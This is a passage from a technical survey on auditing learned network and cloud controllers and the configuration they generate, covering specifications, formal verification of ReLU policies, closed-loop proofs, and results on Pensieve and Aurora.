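# Auditing learned controllers that generate configuration for production systems

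## Learned controllers, the configuration they produce, and what an audit examines

A learned controller is a program that reads the state of a running system and sets or writes that system's configuration. Its behaviour comes from training or automated search, whereas older controllers follow rules written by an engineer. The configuration is the system's settings. It can be a single number, such as the rate at which a server sends packets, or thousands of lines of router commands. It can also be the deployment files that specify which programs a cluster of computers runs and how much memory each program gets. Researchers have proposed learned controllers for networks and cloud systems for more than a decade, and at least one large company, Google, runs them in production.

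An auditor usually looks first at the controller's policy, the function that maps what the controller observes to the actions it takes. The term comes from machine learning and is unrelated to the business rules that network operators also call policies.

### Three sorts of controller

Pensieve, a research system for video streaming, is a neural network that picks the quality of each segment of video just before the player fetches it. Its inputs include how much video is in the player's buffer and how fast the last segment arrived. Its output is one of six bitrates, from 300 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the network observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to increase the reward. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and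 Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) represents the policy of such a controller as a function π from a set of states X, each a list of measurements, to a set of actions A, each a number. According to the paper, these controllers mostly run deterministically after training. The controller takes whichever action the network scores highest, so an auditor can rely on identical readings always producing the same setting.

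Automated search instead produces source code. Borg, the Google system that assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres, uses a short rule to rank the candidate machines for each job. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that a search system of the same name had found a better rule, that the rule had been in production for over a year, and that, by Google's own figure, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added rules for cache replacement and for how the Spanner database tidies its storage.

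*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search in a system called PolicySmith. A person writes a template that specifies the function's inputs and outputs and lists constraints. Code for the Linux kernel, for example, must avoid floating-point arithmetic and unbounded loops. A language model generates many candidates from the template. A checker rejects those that break the constraints, an evaluator runs the rest on recorded workloads and scores them, and the best go back into the model's prompt as examples for the next round. In the caching experiment, the model wrote 25 candidates a round for 20 rounds. The winning program then makes its decisions without the language model.

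When a language model writes router or infrastructure files, its output is the configuration. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) gave three free chatbots a diagram of a six-router network and a single short prompt, then pasted the commands they returned into emulated routers. Such commands can look right but contain errors. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025) list the typical defects as commands that stray from the stated goal, syntax that the device does not support, and references to parts of the network that do not exist.

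### How a small error becomes a large failure

The control plane, the part of the network that computes routes, reads each router's configuration, exchanges messages with neighbouring routers and builds a table of destinations. The data plane forwards packets according to that table, without rereading the configuration for each one. Since the tables depend on messages from other routers, a wrong line in one device's configuration can cause problems elsewhere in the network.

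Gemini 3 Flash, one of Politis's three chatbots, produced a clear example of a fault that appears on routers other than the misconfigured ones. The test connected two networks of three routers each. Routers within each network shared routes through a protocol called OSPF, and one border router on each side exchanged routes with the other side through a second protocol, BGP. Gemini's configuration told the border routers to pass their internal routes outward but omitted the command to pass the other side's routes inward. Both border routers still had complete routing tables, so inspecting those tables would not have revealed the error. The four routers behind them were missing four of the six routes they needed, even though their own configuration files were complete.

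A configuration error has a larger effect on a more important device. Hè and Apostolaki (2026) note in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* that a single edit to one core device can cascade many hops away, and that operators must estimate the reach of a change before every deployment. A backup router offers little protection, because it fails in the same way if it receives the same wrong file. The risk is also greater when a controller acts everywhere. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), Google deployed the Borg rule across its whole fleet, so a flaw in the rule would have been present in every cluster at once.

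The size of a configuration edit does not indicate how much harm it will do. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, point out that changing a few lines may badly disrupt a network, while a much longer rewrite can leave its behaviour unchanged. Politis makes the same point with four different sets of commands that all enable OSPF on the same four interfaces. Two of these sets score only about 0.55 on a standard measure of text similarity, where 1 means identical. Comparing the text of a generated file with a reference file is therefore a weak check, and the better studies compute how the network would behave with the generated file.

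### What a good average leaves open

Developers of learned controllers usually report average performance over a set of benchmark conditions, and it is often very good. Sage, a neural network that sets sending rates, beats older methods on average throughput and delay. However, *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) reports that on a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage delivered 94% less throughput than BBR, a hand-designed method. BBR ran close to the link's capacity, so high throughput was possible under those conditions. Sage fell short because it cut its sending rate sharply in response to losses that didn't require it.

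If such conditions made up one thousandth of an operator's traffic, a 94% loss there would lower the overall average by less than 0.1%. No benchmark table would show a drop that small, but the customers behind that link would have almost no service. A controller with a high average can therefore still have a severe, avoidable failure. A deliberate search for bad cases can find such a failure, but it does not measure how often the conditions that cause it occur.

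The average score of a program found by search also depends on which workloads it covers. Each of the eight caching rules that Dwivedula and colleagues report matched or beat all 14 established methods on the one recorded workload for which the search had tuned it. On the other workloads in the same collections, each rule beat every established method in 14% to 64% of cases, depending on the rule. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the rules did not overfit to a single recording, but a buyer who saw only the score from the search would expect too much. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* warns that programs from such searches can overfit their evaluator.

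### Policy, configuration and closed loop

An auditor needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what must or must not happen. Its form depends on what the auditor is examining.

For a policy, Zangooei and colleagues use statements about pairs of inputs. For every state x in a stated range, and every permitted change s to that state, they require

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

where f compares the two actions and d is the tolerance. If f is the absolute difference and s is small, the statement expresses robustness: a small error of measurement causes at most a bounded change of output. If s raises one input only and f measures movement in the wrong direction, it expresses monotonicity. More packet loss, for instance, should never produce a higher sending rate.

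A configuration's specification describes the traffic that should result. Protogeros and colleagues use four kinds of statement about traffic from router r to destination p: that it can reach p, that it cannot reach p, that it always passes through router w (a firewall, say), and that it spreads over n paths.

The third object is the closed loop of controller and system together. Each action changes the system, which affects what the controller observes next. A specification for the loop has to describe behavior over time, for example that routes settle within five minutes of a change in traffic.

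A controller that chooses link weights shows how much these three can differ. In OSPF, every link has a numeric weight, and routers send traffic along the path with the smallest total weight, so raising a link's weight pushes traffic off it. Suppose two offices are connected by a north link and a south link, each able to carry 10 gigabits per second, and one office sends the other a steady 8 gigabits per second. Once a minute, the controller reads the load on each link, and the policy it learned in training sets each weight to 1 plus ten times the load.

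The policy and every configuration it produces pass their audits, yet the routes never settle when the policy runs in a loop with the network. The policy passes because more load never lowers a weight, and an error of 0.1 gigabits in a reading changes a weight by at most 1. Each configuration passes because the offices stay connected and no link exceeds its capacity. But when all the traffic is on the north link, the policy sets the north weight to 81 and the south weight to 1, so the routers move everything south. A minute later the weights are reversed, and the routers move everything back.

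Something close to this happened on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Khanna and Zinky report in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* that the network used packet delay, averaged over ten seconds, as the cost of a link. This worked under light and moderate traffic but made routing unstable under heavy load. In July 1987 engineers revised the link costs but kept the route-finding algorithm. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan work through the same oscillation on four routers.

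Two changes to the example produce the other mismatches. In the first, the south link can carry only 5 gigabits per second. The policy still passes because it reads load but not capacity, yet the first configuration that moves the traffic south puts 8 gigabits per second on that link. In the second, the links have equal capacity again and retraining has stopped the oscillation, so at ordinary loads the weights stay at 10 for north and 20 for south. But the retrained policy also has a flaw that violates monotonicity: it gives a weight of 1 to any link whose reading exceeds 12 gigabits per second. No link can carry more than 10, so every configuration is good and the loop is stable until a broken meter on the south link reports 13 and the policy moves all the traffic onto that link. Whether the flaw counts depends on the range of readings that the auditor wrote into the specification.

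*Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) includes a learned method for this task in which an agent assigns a weight to one link at a time and receives a higher reward as the links become less busy. *Fast Traffic Engineering by Gradient Descent with Learned Differentiable Routing* (2022) reports weights that lowered the load on the busiest link by about 25% on average, compared with a common default. In rare cases the default was better, so the paper proposes checking the final weights before deployment and falling back on the default where necessary. This check audits only the configuration, so it would catch the overloaded south link but miss the oscillation.

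The three objects also require different access. To examine a policy, the auditor needs the network's parameters or the program's source code. To examine a configuration, the auditor needs the files and a model of how routers interpret them. The loop requires the most access. Hè and colleagues judge a proof of Sage's throughput intractable in practice, because it would have to model the neural network together with the Linux kernel's packet timing, the queues and the changing links over hundreds of round trips. Auditors mostly run the loop, in simulation or under supervision, and watch how it behaves.

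### Verification, testing, explanation and audit

Testing runs the controller or the configuration on chosen cases. A failed case gives the auditor a counterexample, which is a concrete input or network condition under which the specification does not hold. If every case passes, the auditor knows only that the specification holds for those cases. Verification establishes that the specification holds for every case in a stated range. For the two-link policy, this takes one line of algebra. The weight is 1 plus ten times the load, so it rises whenever the load does. Testing a thousand load readings would leave the loads between them unchecked.

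A verification method is sound if every specification it reports as holding does hold in the model under analysis. Hè and Apostolaki built a logical model of an emulated network with the help of a language model, then used a solver to reason about it. The solver's deductions are sound with respect to the logical model, whose rules matched 97.4% of the held-out network behaviour. A correct deduction from those rules can therefore still be wrong about the network, so an auditor should ask for evidence about the model separately from the proof.

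Many practical checks test only a necessary condition of correctness. In *Can You Check That?*, Masood and Nofal (2026) study such checks on the output of small language models. For example, when a model translates an operator's request into formal rules, every address in the rules should appear in the request, and the number of rules should roughly match the number of demands. Output that fails these checks is wrong, but so were 5.6% of the translations that passed in their trials. For a looser check on templates for log files, the figure reached 30%.

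An explanation describes why the controller acted as it did. One common technique is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that a person can read, such as a decision tree, to imitate the controller. Hè and colleagues object that surrogates lose accuracy in the rare conditions where the worst failures occur. Even with a faithful explanation, the auditor still has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

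An audit examines the evidence that a controller and the configuration it generates are fit for use, and the auditor must be able to reject them. If a team runs a verifier but ships regardless of the result, that verification is not an audit.

Most published proofs about learned policies concern controllers that set numerical parameters, such as bitrates, sending rates and shares of a resource, where the neural network is small and the specification is a short inequality. Most work on written configuration checks the output, not the model that wrote it. Lira and colleagues compare ten language-model systems, including their own, and credit only two with verifying a configuration before deployment and six with trying it in an emulated or simulated network.

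A proof about a controller's policy covers every decision the controller will make within the stated range, until someone retrains it. An operator who checks router files instead has to check each one separately, but can use the same tool whether a language model or an engineer wrote the file.

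## Which features of control logic make a proof feasible

To prove that a policy meets its specification, a verification program has to rule out every counterexample. The inputs are usually real numbers, which are too numerous to try one at a time, so the program divides them into a finite number of cases. In each case the policy follows one formula, and the program calculates whether the specification holds. A proof is feasible when there are few cases and the formulas are simple, which depends mostly on how the policy is built.

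### An autoscaler with two hidden units

An autoscaler decides how many copies of a program, called replicas, a service runs. Take one that reads two numbers between 0 and 1: the load x, which is the share of the replicas' capacity in use, and the error rate e, which is the share of requests that fail. Its policy is a tiny neural network that sets the replica count, before rounding, to

y = 10 + 40·ReLU(2x − 1) − 10·ReLU(x − e).

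Each of the two hidden units computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and is active when its input z is positive. The overload unit, ReLU(2x − 1), is active when the load x exceeds 0.5. The comparison unit, ReLU(x − e), is active when the load exceeds the error rate e. The operator's specification is monotonicity in load, which means that at any fixed error rate, more load must never reduce the number of replicas.

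Each unit is either active or inactive, which makes four regions. In each region the ReLUs disappear and y becomes an ordinary linear formula.

| Region | Overload unit | Comparison unit | Replica count y | Slope in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.5 and x ≤ e | inactive | inactive | 10 | 0 |
| x ≤ 0.5 and x > e | inactive | active | 10 − 10x + 10e | −10 |
| x > 0.5 and x ≤ e | active | inactive | 80x − 30 | 80 |
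| x > 0.5 and x > e | active | active | 70x − 30 + 10e | 70 |

The slope of −10 violates the specification. With no errors, a rise in load from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the replicas from 8 to 6. The count falls to a minimum of 5 at a load of 0.5 and does not return to 10 until the load is about 0.57.

Tests could easily miss this. An engineer who load-tests an autoscaler naturally concentrates on heavy load, and every test with x above 0.5 would show the replica count rising steeply, as it should. The faulty region covers only one eighth of the possible inputs, but a healthy service with few errors and moderate traffic would spend most of its time there.

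Changing the −10 in the policy to +10 makes the slopes 0, 10, 80 and 90, and the specification holds. We can tell this without computing the slopes, because both 2x − 1 and x − e increase with x, a ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease, and the policy now adds the two units with positive coefficients. This argument uses only the signs of the weights, so it would work just as well for a thousand units.

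As a side effect, the corrected policy uses fewer replicas as the error rate e rises, because e enters the comparison unit with a minus sign. At a load of 0.4, raising e from 0 to 0.4 lowers the count from 14 to 10. The original policy added replicas as errors increased. A proof of monotonicity in load doesn't cover the error rate, so an operator who cares about both has to specify both. Replacing x − e with x + e in the corrected policy would satisfy both specifications.

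### Case splitting and NP-completeness

For a larger network, a verification program divides the problem as it goes instead of listing the regions in advance. It picks one unit and splits the problem in two, once assuming that the unit is active and once that it is inactive, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. Once the program has fixed the state of every unit, only linear inequalities remain, and a standard linear-programming solver settles those quickly. However, n units can lead to 2ⁿ sub-problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017). The autoscaler's four units produce at most 16, but a network with 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰.

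Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, such as an unsafe one. The problem is in the class NP roughly because anyone who has such an input can confirm it by running the network once. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in that class. A method that solved it quickly for every network would therefore also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those.

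The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with three terms each, and a solution makes at least one term true in every clause. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where the q's are the clause's three terms. This comes to 1 if at least one term is true and to 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the input solves the puzzle. Since real inputs could also take values such as 0.5, additional units are there to keep each one close to 0 or 1.

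Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in this proof. The proof did not limit how many digits a counterexample might need, and its method for keeping inputs near 0 or 1 did not fully work. They repaired both gaps, so the result still holds.

The NP-completeness of reachability describes how the work grows in the worst case as networks get larger, and implies nothing about how hard one particular small network is to check. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, an algorithm can decide reachability in polynomial time. A network with ten ReLU units needs at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has. An earlier version of their work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies the number of ReLU units as the parameter that makes the problem hard.

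Some much larger networks can be verified too. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 ReLU units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20. Their solver delays splitting units into cases for as long as it can, and many units never needed to be split. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the worst case is still exponential and that the gain is empirical.

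The autoscaler is a small example of why many combinations can be ruled out. A general tool would check monotonicity by comparing two copies of the network, one at load x and one at a higher load x′. The two copies together have four units, which gives 16 combinations. But a unit active at x must also be active at x′, which rules out seven of them before any solver starts.

Making a network shallow doesn't necessarily make it easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. They separately prove the same for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative number, zero and one positive number). A wide network can still be hard to verify when the specification is simple. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), proving an upper limit on a single output is hard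 for a network with one hidden layer, whatever the limit and whatever full-dimensional range of inputs the specification covers.

Having few inputs helps more, provided that the network is also shallow. With two inputs, each unit in a single hidden layer draws one straight line across the plane of possible inputs. Sixty-four lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions, a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ combinations that 64 units have on paper. With ten inputs, though, the same 64 units can produce more than 180 billion regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the general bound: the number of regions grows at most in proportion to

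n^((ℓ−1)d),

for d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, with at most n units in each hidden layer. They also prove that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This is a widely used assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Depth alone can cause the difficulty: the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if there is no limit on the number of layers.

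### Features that simplify a single decision

Piecewise linearity makes each case easy. Inside a region of a ReLU network, the solver deals only with straight lines and flat boundaries, and its answer is exact. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid has no such regions, so the verifier typically has to enclose the curve between simpler bounds. If the bounds are loose, it may fail to prove a specification that is true. A network with no activation functions is linear everywhere, so linear programming can check linear limits on its inputs and outputs without splitting the problem into cases.

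A small, finite set of actions lets the verifier replace one broad question with a list of narrow ones. For controllers such as Pensieve, which has one output neuron for each of its six bitrates, Zangooei and colleagues split a specification into sub-properties, each of which compares particular output neurons in two copies of the network. To prove that a fuller video buffer never leads to a lower bitrate, the verifier checks each of the 15 possible drops from one bitrate to a lower one. For example, it checks whether the network can choose 4.3 megabits per second at one buffer level and 300 kilobits per second at a slightly fuller one. A controller with a thousand settings would require 499,500 such checks. A single numerical output, like the autoscaler's, is also manageable because its specification is one inequality.

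If a controller is deterministic, the verifier has only one action to follow from each state. If the controller chooses actions at random, the verifier must either calculate probabilities or allow for every action it might take. With six bitrates and ten decisions, there are about 60 million possible sequences from one starting state, whereas a deterministic policy in a predictable system produces one. Most controllers of this kind stop sampling once training ends, so the deployed version is both easier to verify and more relevant than the training version.

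A controller that is monotonic by construction needs no search to prove the specifications that monotonicity covers. A designer can build one by allowing only weights of zero or more on the paths from the relevant input to the output, as in the corrected autoscaler. Monotonicity also simplifies other questions, such as finding the maximum replica count. The corrected policy rises with load and falls with errors, so the maximum must occur at x = 1 and e = 0, where a single evaluation of the formula gives 60.

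The sign check can reject a monotone policy. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) contains a minus sign but never falls; it rises from x = 0 to x = 0.5 and is flat elsewhere. An auditor should treat a failed sign check as a reason to examine the regions, not as a counterexample.

### Memory, loops and repeated decisions

A controller's memory adds to what the verifier has to check. If the policy reads the last ten measurements, the verifier can treat them as ten inputs, and the methods above still apply, though they require more computation. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, and that state can depend on every earlier input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) treats the emptiness problem for these networks, which is to determine whether any sequence of inputs leads the network to accept, as undecidable. This means that no algorithm can solve it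 correctly for every recurrent network.

Loops inside a program cause a similar difficulty. A program without loops has a finite number of paths, and a verifier can translate each one into a formula. It can do the same for a loop with a fixed maximum number of iterations by writing them out one after another. If nothing limits the number of iterations, the formula may have no maximum length, and the program may never finish. The Linux kernel's restrictions on loops avoid this problem.

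The controller and the system run in a closed loop even when the policy itself contains no loop. Suppose that the work arriving at the service would keep D replicas fully busy. If the autoscaler runs y replicas, the next load reading is D/y, or 1 if there is more work than the replicas can handle. To limit cost, the operator wants a guarantee that the autoscaler never requests more than 15 replicas if D never exceeds 4 and the load starts at 0.4 or less.

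Bounded unrolling chains together T copies of the policy and of the system model, so that each action determines the next observation. A solver then searches for a violation anywhere in the chain. For the original autoscaler, the solver finds no violation in one step, because a load of up to 0.4 never produces more than 10 replicas. It finds a counterexample when the chain is extended to two steps. With D = 4 and no errors, the policy responds to a load of 0.4 by cutting the service to 6 replicas. This raises the load to about 0.67, and the policy then requests 16.7 replicas.

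The computation needed for unrolling grows quickly with the number of steps. Each copy of the policy has four activation patterns, so T steps have up to 4ᵀ sequences of patterns, which is about a million at T = 10. If the autoscaler acts once a minute, a proof for T = 10 covers ten minutes. Unrolling either produces a counterexample that is real within the model or proves that no violation occurs within T steps, though a violation at step T + 1 remains possible.

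To prove that a system stays safe for an unlimited time, a verifier needs an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) lists three conditions for this set: it must contain every starting state, it must contain no unsafe state, and every step from a state in the set must lead to a state in the set.

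For the corrected autoscaler, the set "load at most 0.4" is enough to prove that requests stay below the limit of 15 replicas. The load starts in this set by assumption. The corrected policy never requests fewer than 10 replicas, so the next load is at most 4/10 = 0.4. At loads up to 0.4, it requests at most 14 replicas. These three checks cover every future step without unrolling. The same set fails for the original policy, which can drop to 6 replicas and push the load above 0.4.

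In general, a failed candidate set proves nothing about the system, because the step that leaves the set may begin in a state the system never reaches. A smaller or differently shaped set might then still work. Finding a set that works is the hard part, and a given tool is not guaranteed to find one.

An invariant also depends on its assumptions. If D is 12 instead of 4, the corrected autoscaler never settles. With no errors, it requests 60 replicas when the load is 1, which lowers the load to 0.2. It then cuts back to 12 replicas, and the load returns to 1. The replica count swings between 12 and 60 as long as demand stays at 12, much as the traffic swung between the two office links.

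This example needed only simple arithmetic, although D/y is not linear even where the policy is, but physical systems take more work. Zhu and colleagues verify a one-line program that balances an upright pendulum by adding −12.05 times the angle to −5.87 times the angular velocity. A constraint solver searches for a polynomial that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. If such a polynomial exists, the pendulum cannot fall in the model. Zhu and colleagues report that the neural-network verifiers of the time were ineffective at proving the same property for a neural controller over unlimited time.

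### Dividing the problem into parts

Suppose a second autoscaler of the same design manages a database behind the web service. Together they have 16 activation patterns per step, or about a trillion sequences over ten steps. Checking each autoscaler separately involves at most about two million sequences in total.

To separate them, the engineer writes a local contract stating what one part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The web service might guarantee that it never sends the database more work than four replicas can handle. The engineer can then use that limit in the proof for the database autoscaler without considering how the web service works, just as the invariant above relied on D never exceeding 4. Contracts between neighbouring routers work the same way.

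Someone still has to prove the web service's guarantee, and the reasoning may be circular if that guarantee depends in turn on the database responding promptly. A sound proof has to show that neither part can break its contract first. If the designer cannot find a contract that is both true and strong enough, the proof has to cover the parts together, in all their combinations.

### Trees, networks, programs and language models

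These features differ widely between the usual forms of policy.

| Form of policy | One case for the verifier | What multiplies the cases | How to build in monotonicity | Memory and loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | One leaf: a box of inputs with a fixed output | Number of leaves | Order the leaf values along the input | None |
| Tree ensemble | One overlapping set of leaves, one from each tree | Leaves per tree, multiplied across trees | Make every tree monotone and add them | None |
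| ReLU network | One region with a linear formula | Units, layers and inputs | Restrict the signs of the weights | None, unless recurrent |
| Loop-free program | One path through the branches | Number of branches | Check each path and the jumps between paths | Only the variables that it stores |
| Large language model | No exact linear case | Billions of parameters and the length of the text | No practical method for free text | Reads its own earlier output and repeats until it stops |

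A single decision tree is the easiest form of control logic to verify. It compares inputs with thresholds, and a tree ten comparisons deep has at most 1,024 leaves. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, which usually improves its predictions but multiplies the cases to check. Twenty trees of that depth have up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most of these cannot occur because no single input can reach every leaf in the combination, and a solver designed for trees can rule out many of them at once.

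Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, tested how well this works in a closed loop. In one of their benchmarks, based on a logistics problem at Airbus, a policy moves aircraft parts between transport planes, storage racks and a factory, and a state is unsafe if every rack is full. The method groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy can move the system from a state in one to a state in the other. If no chain of such moves connects a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If a chain exists, it may be an artefact of the coarse grouping, so the method adds conditions and tries again until it finds a proof, finds a real unsafe path or runs out of time.

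Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate neural networks and then verified both. The trees were nearly always faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. In several instances, verification succeeded for the trees, sometimes within seconds, but reached the 12-hour limit for the neural network. The trees usually chose the same action as the network in almost every state, although good ones were sometimes difficult to train for the Airbus problem.

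Much of that advantage depends on the solver. A specialised tool for tree ensembles was at least ten times faster than two general-purpose solvers on the same trees, except on the smallest benchmarks. The form of the specification also matters, because the specialised tool accepts only limits on individual variables. Jain and colleagues therefore had to translate a condition such as y − x = 3 into additional trees, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition.

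General-purpose model checkers, which explore the possible executions of a system model, remain competitive on tree benchmarks. The one in the study offered bounded unrolling and several methods for finding invariants. It did better than the specialised method on some of the tree benchmarks and worse on about half. On the neural policies, its only result was finding unsafe paths in one problem.

A loop-free program can be as simple as the one for the pendulum, or it can have hundreds of branches that each involve multiplication and division. Its length is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, because ten lines that multiply inputs together may be harder to verify than a hundred lines of threshold comparisons.

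A large language model lacks nearly all the features that help. Its attention layers, which weigh the parts of a text against each other, use exponentials, so the model is not piecewise linear. Its possible outputs are all texts up to some length, and operators often run it with random sampling. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so every answer is a closed loop of hundreds or thousands of steps. Even a perfect verifier would lack a specification, since nobody has written down in mathematical terms which prompts should lead to which router files. The file itself is far better suited to a proof because it is finite and doesn't change while the verifier works, and because an engineer can specify the traffic that should result.

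### What the restrictions cost

A policy simple enough to verify may be too simple to perform well. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) suggest that the growth in complexity that made learned robot controllers viable also limits confidence in them. Zhu and colleagues cite a robot that learned to stand up with a linear policy but could not learn to walk efficiently with one. Restricting a network's weights also limits the functions it can represent. For example, the output of a ReLU network with no negative weights can only curve upwards, so the network cannot represent an autoscaler that adds replicas quickly at first and then levels off.

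Sometimes a small change restores what the restriction removed. Applying min(50, y) to the corrected autoscaler's output caps it at 50 replicas, and the policy stays monotone because taking a minimum never reverses an increase. More broadly, Zhu and colleagues keep the neural network for performance and let the simple program take over when the network proposes an action that would take the system outside the invariant. The program then only has to be safe, which may require much less than performing well. They note that a proof about the program does not carry over to the network it imitates. For example, in a robot benchmark, Jain and colleagues found that the tree ensembles were safe although the neural network used to train them was not.

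The best direct evidence on the trade-off comes from *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, by Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues. They replaced the hidden units of a neural network with logical formulas built from "and" and "or", and trained the result to imitate ordinary networks on 26 planning problems. Verification of the ordinary networks finished within 24 hours on 5 problems. It finished on 12 for formula policies trained to copy only the original network's choice of action, and these policies reached their goals about as often as the originals. It finished on 16 for policies trained to copy the network's score for every action, but these performed much worse on some problems.

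Most of the policies whose verification finished were unsafe. Only 1 of the 12 policies in the better-performing group was safe, and 4 of the 16 in the other. The ordinary networks also had 4 proofs of safety. So the simpler form mainly made it quicker to show that a policy was unsafe. That is still useful in an audit, but it is a weaker result than the headline figures suggest.

One restriction in the study shortened the formulas without lowering the average rate of reaching the goal. Putrich and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the system's state to the formula policies. One gave them a separate yes-or-no input for every possible value of every variable. The other used only the conditions that already appeared in the system's own model, such as whether one quantity was at most 5. For the policies that imitated the choice of action, the second method cut the average formula from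 47 terms to 6 and the number of unfinished verifications from 19 to 14. The average rate of reaching the goal was 81% with the long formulas and 82% with the short ones.

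## Proofs about neural-network controllers

Many of the neural networks proposed for network control are small compared with those used in other fields. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021) lists 13 of them. DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster, has 20 neurons. Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, has 48. They can be this small because their inputs are a few meaningful measurements, such as delay or buffer level, rather than the raw pixels that a vision network uses. Small networks with meaningful inputs are well suited to verification, and two research groups published proofs about such controllers in 2021.

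### Early results on Pensieve and Aurora

*Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, by Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, computes how far the inputs to Pensieve, the video controller, would have to move from two fixed states before the chosen bitrate could change. In the first state, throughput was constant and the buffer was at its average level. The second state came from test data, and in it the network gave several bitrates similar scores. If all inputs could move at once, the required distance was 8.1% of each input's range in the first state and 4.2% in the second. If only the buffer reading could move, it was 33.5% and 14% of that input's range.

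They also let one group of inputs take any value while the rest stayed fixed. No sizes for the next video segment could change the decision in either state. The controller would have made the same choice even if its inputs had given the 750-kilobit version the same size as the 4.3-megabit version.

Earlier researchers had noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose 1.2 megabits per second, but they had only looked at a limited set of recordings. In their most useful result, Dethise and colleagues proved that if the last four throughput measurements were all 1.2 megabits per second, no combination of the other inputs could give that bitrate the highest score. A deployed Pensieve that always takes the top-scoring bitrate would therefore never choose 1.2 megabits per second in the conditions that suit that bitrate best.

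Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a tool that checks several decisions in a row by bounded unrolling. Aurora violated two of their four specifications. The first required Aurora to eventually raise its sending rate when latency was within 1% of its minimum and no packets were lost, but whiRL found a two-step cycle in which the controller keeps cutting the rate until it reaches the lowest possible value and stays there. The second required Aurora to cut its rate at once when at least half the packets were lost, but whiRL found a case in which it held the rate steady. The tool found no violations of the other two specifications as far as it could check. The third required Aurora not to get stuck at one rate in excellent conditions, and whiRL found no violation within ten steps. The fourth required Aurora to eventually slow down under heavy loss, and whiRL proved this for up to eight steps,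 but the nine-step query ran past 24 hours.

whiRL found videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate for every segment after the first, even though each one downloaded faster than it played. It found no violation of the opposite requirement, that Pensieve should not persist with higher bitrates on a very poor connection. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the training reward explains the difference, because it penalised interruptions in playback much more than wasted bandwidth.

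These counterexamples come from modified versions of the controllers. Aurora's original network used a smooth activation function that the verifier could not handle, so the researchers replaced it with ReLUs and retrained. This produced a different network that earned similar rewards. They also point out that whiRL did not model the hand-written checks that override the network in some of the real systems.

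### Two copies of one policy

Zangooei and colleagues call all these earlier checks point properties, meaning that a person fixes both the starting state and the action to compare against. A symbolic property leaves both open and covers a range of states. The label "point" is a little unfair, because some of the earlier checks also covered ranges. The proof about 1.2 megabits fixed only four of Pensieve's 25 inputs, and the Aurora specifications allowed small ranges of latency and any loss rate above one half. But in each case somebody still had to name the action that would be wrong, which is easy on a perfect or terrible connection but hard in between, where nobody knows which bitrate is right.

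Their tool, diffRL, avoids the problem by comparing the controller with itself. It uses the specification introduced in the first section, now with explicit limits on the change s:

for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

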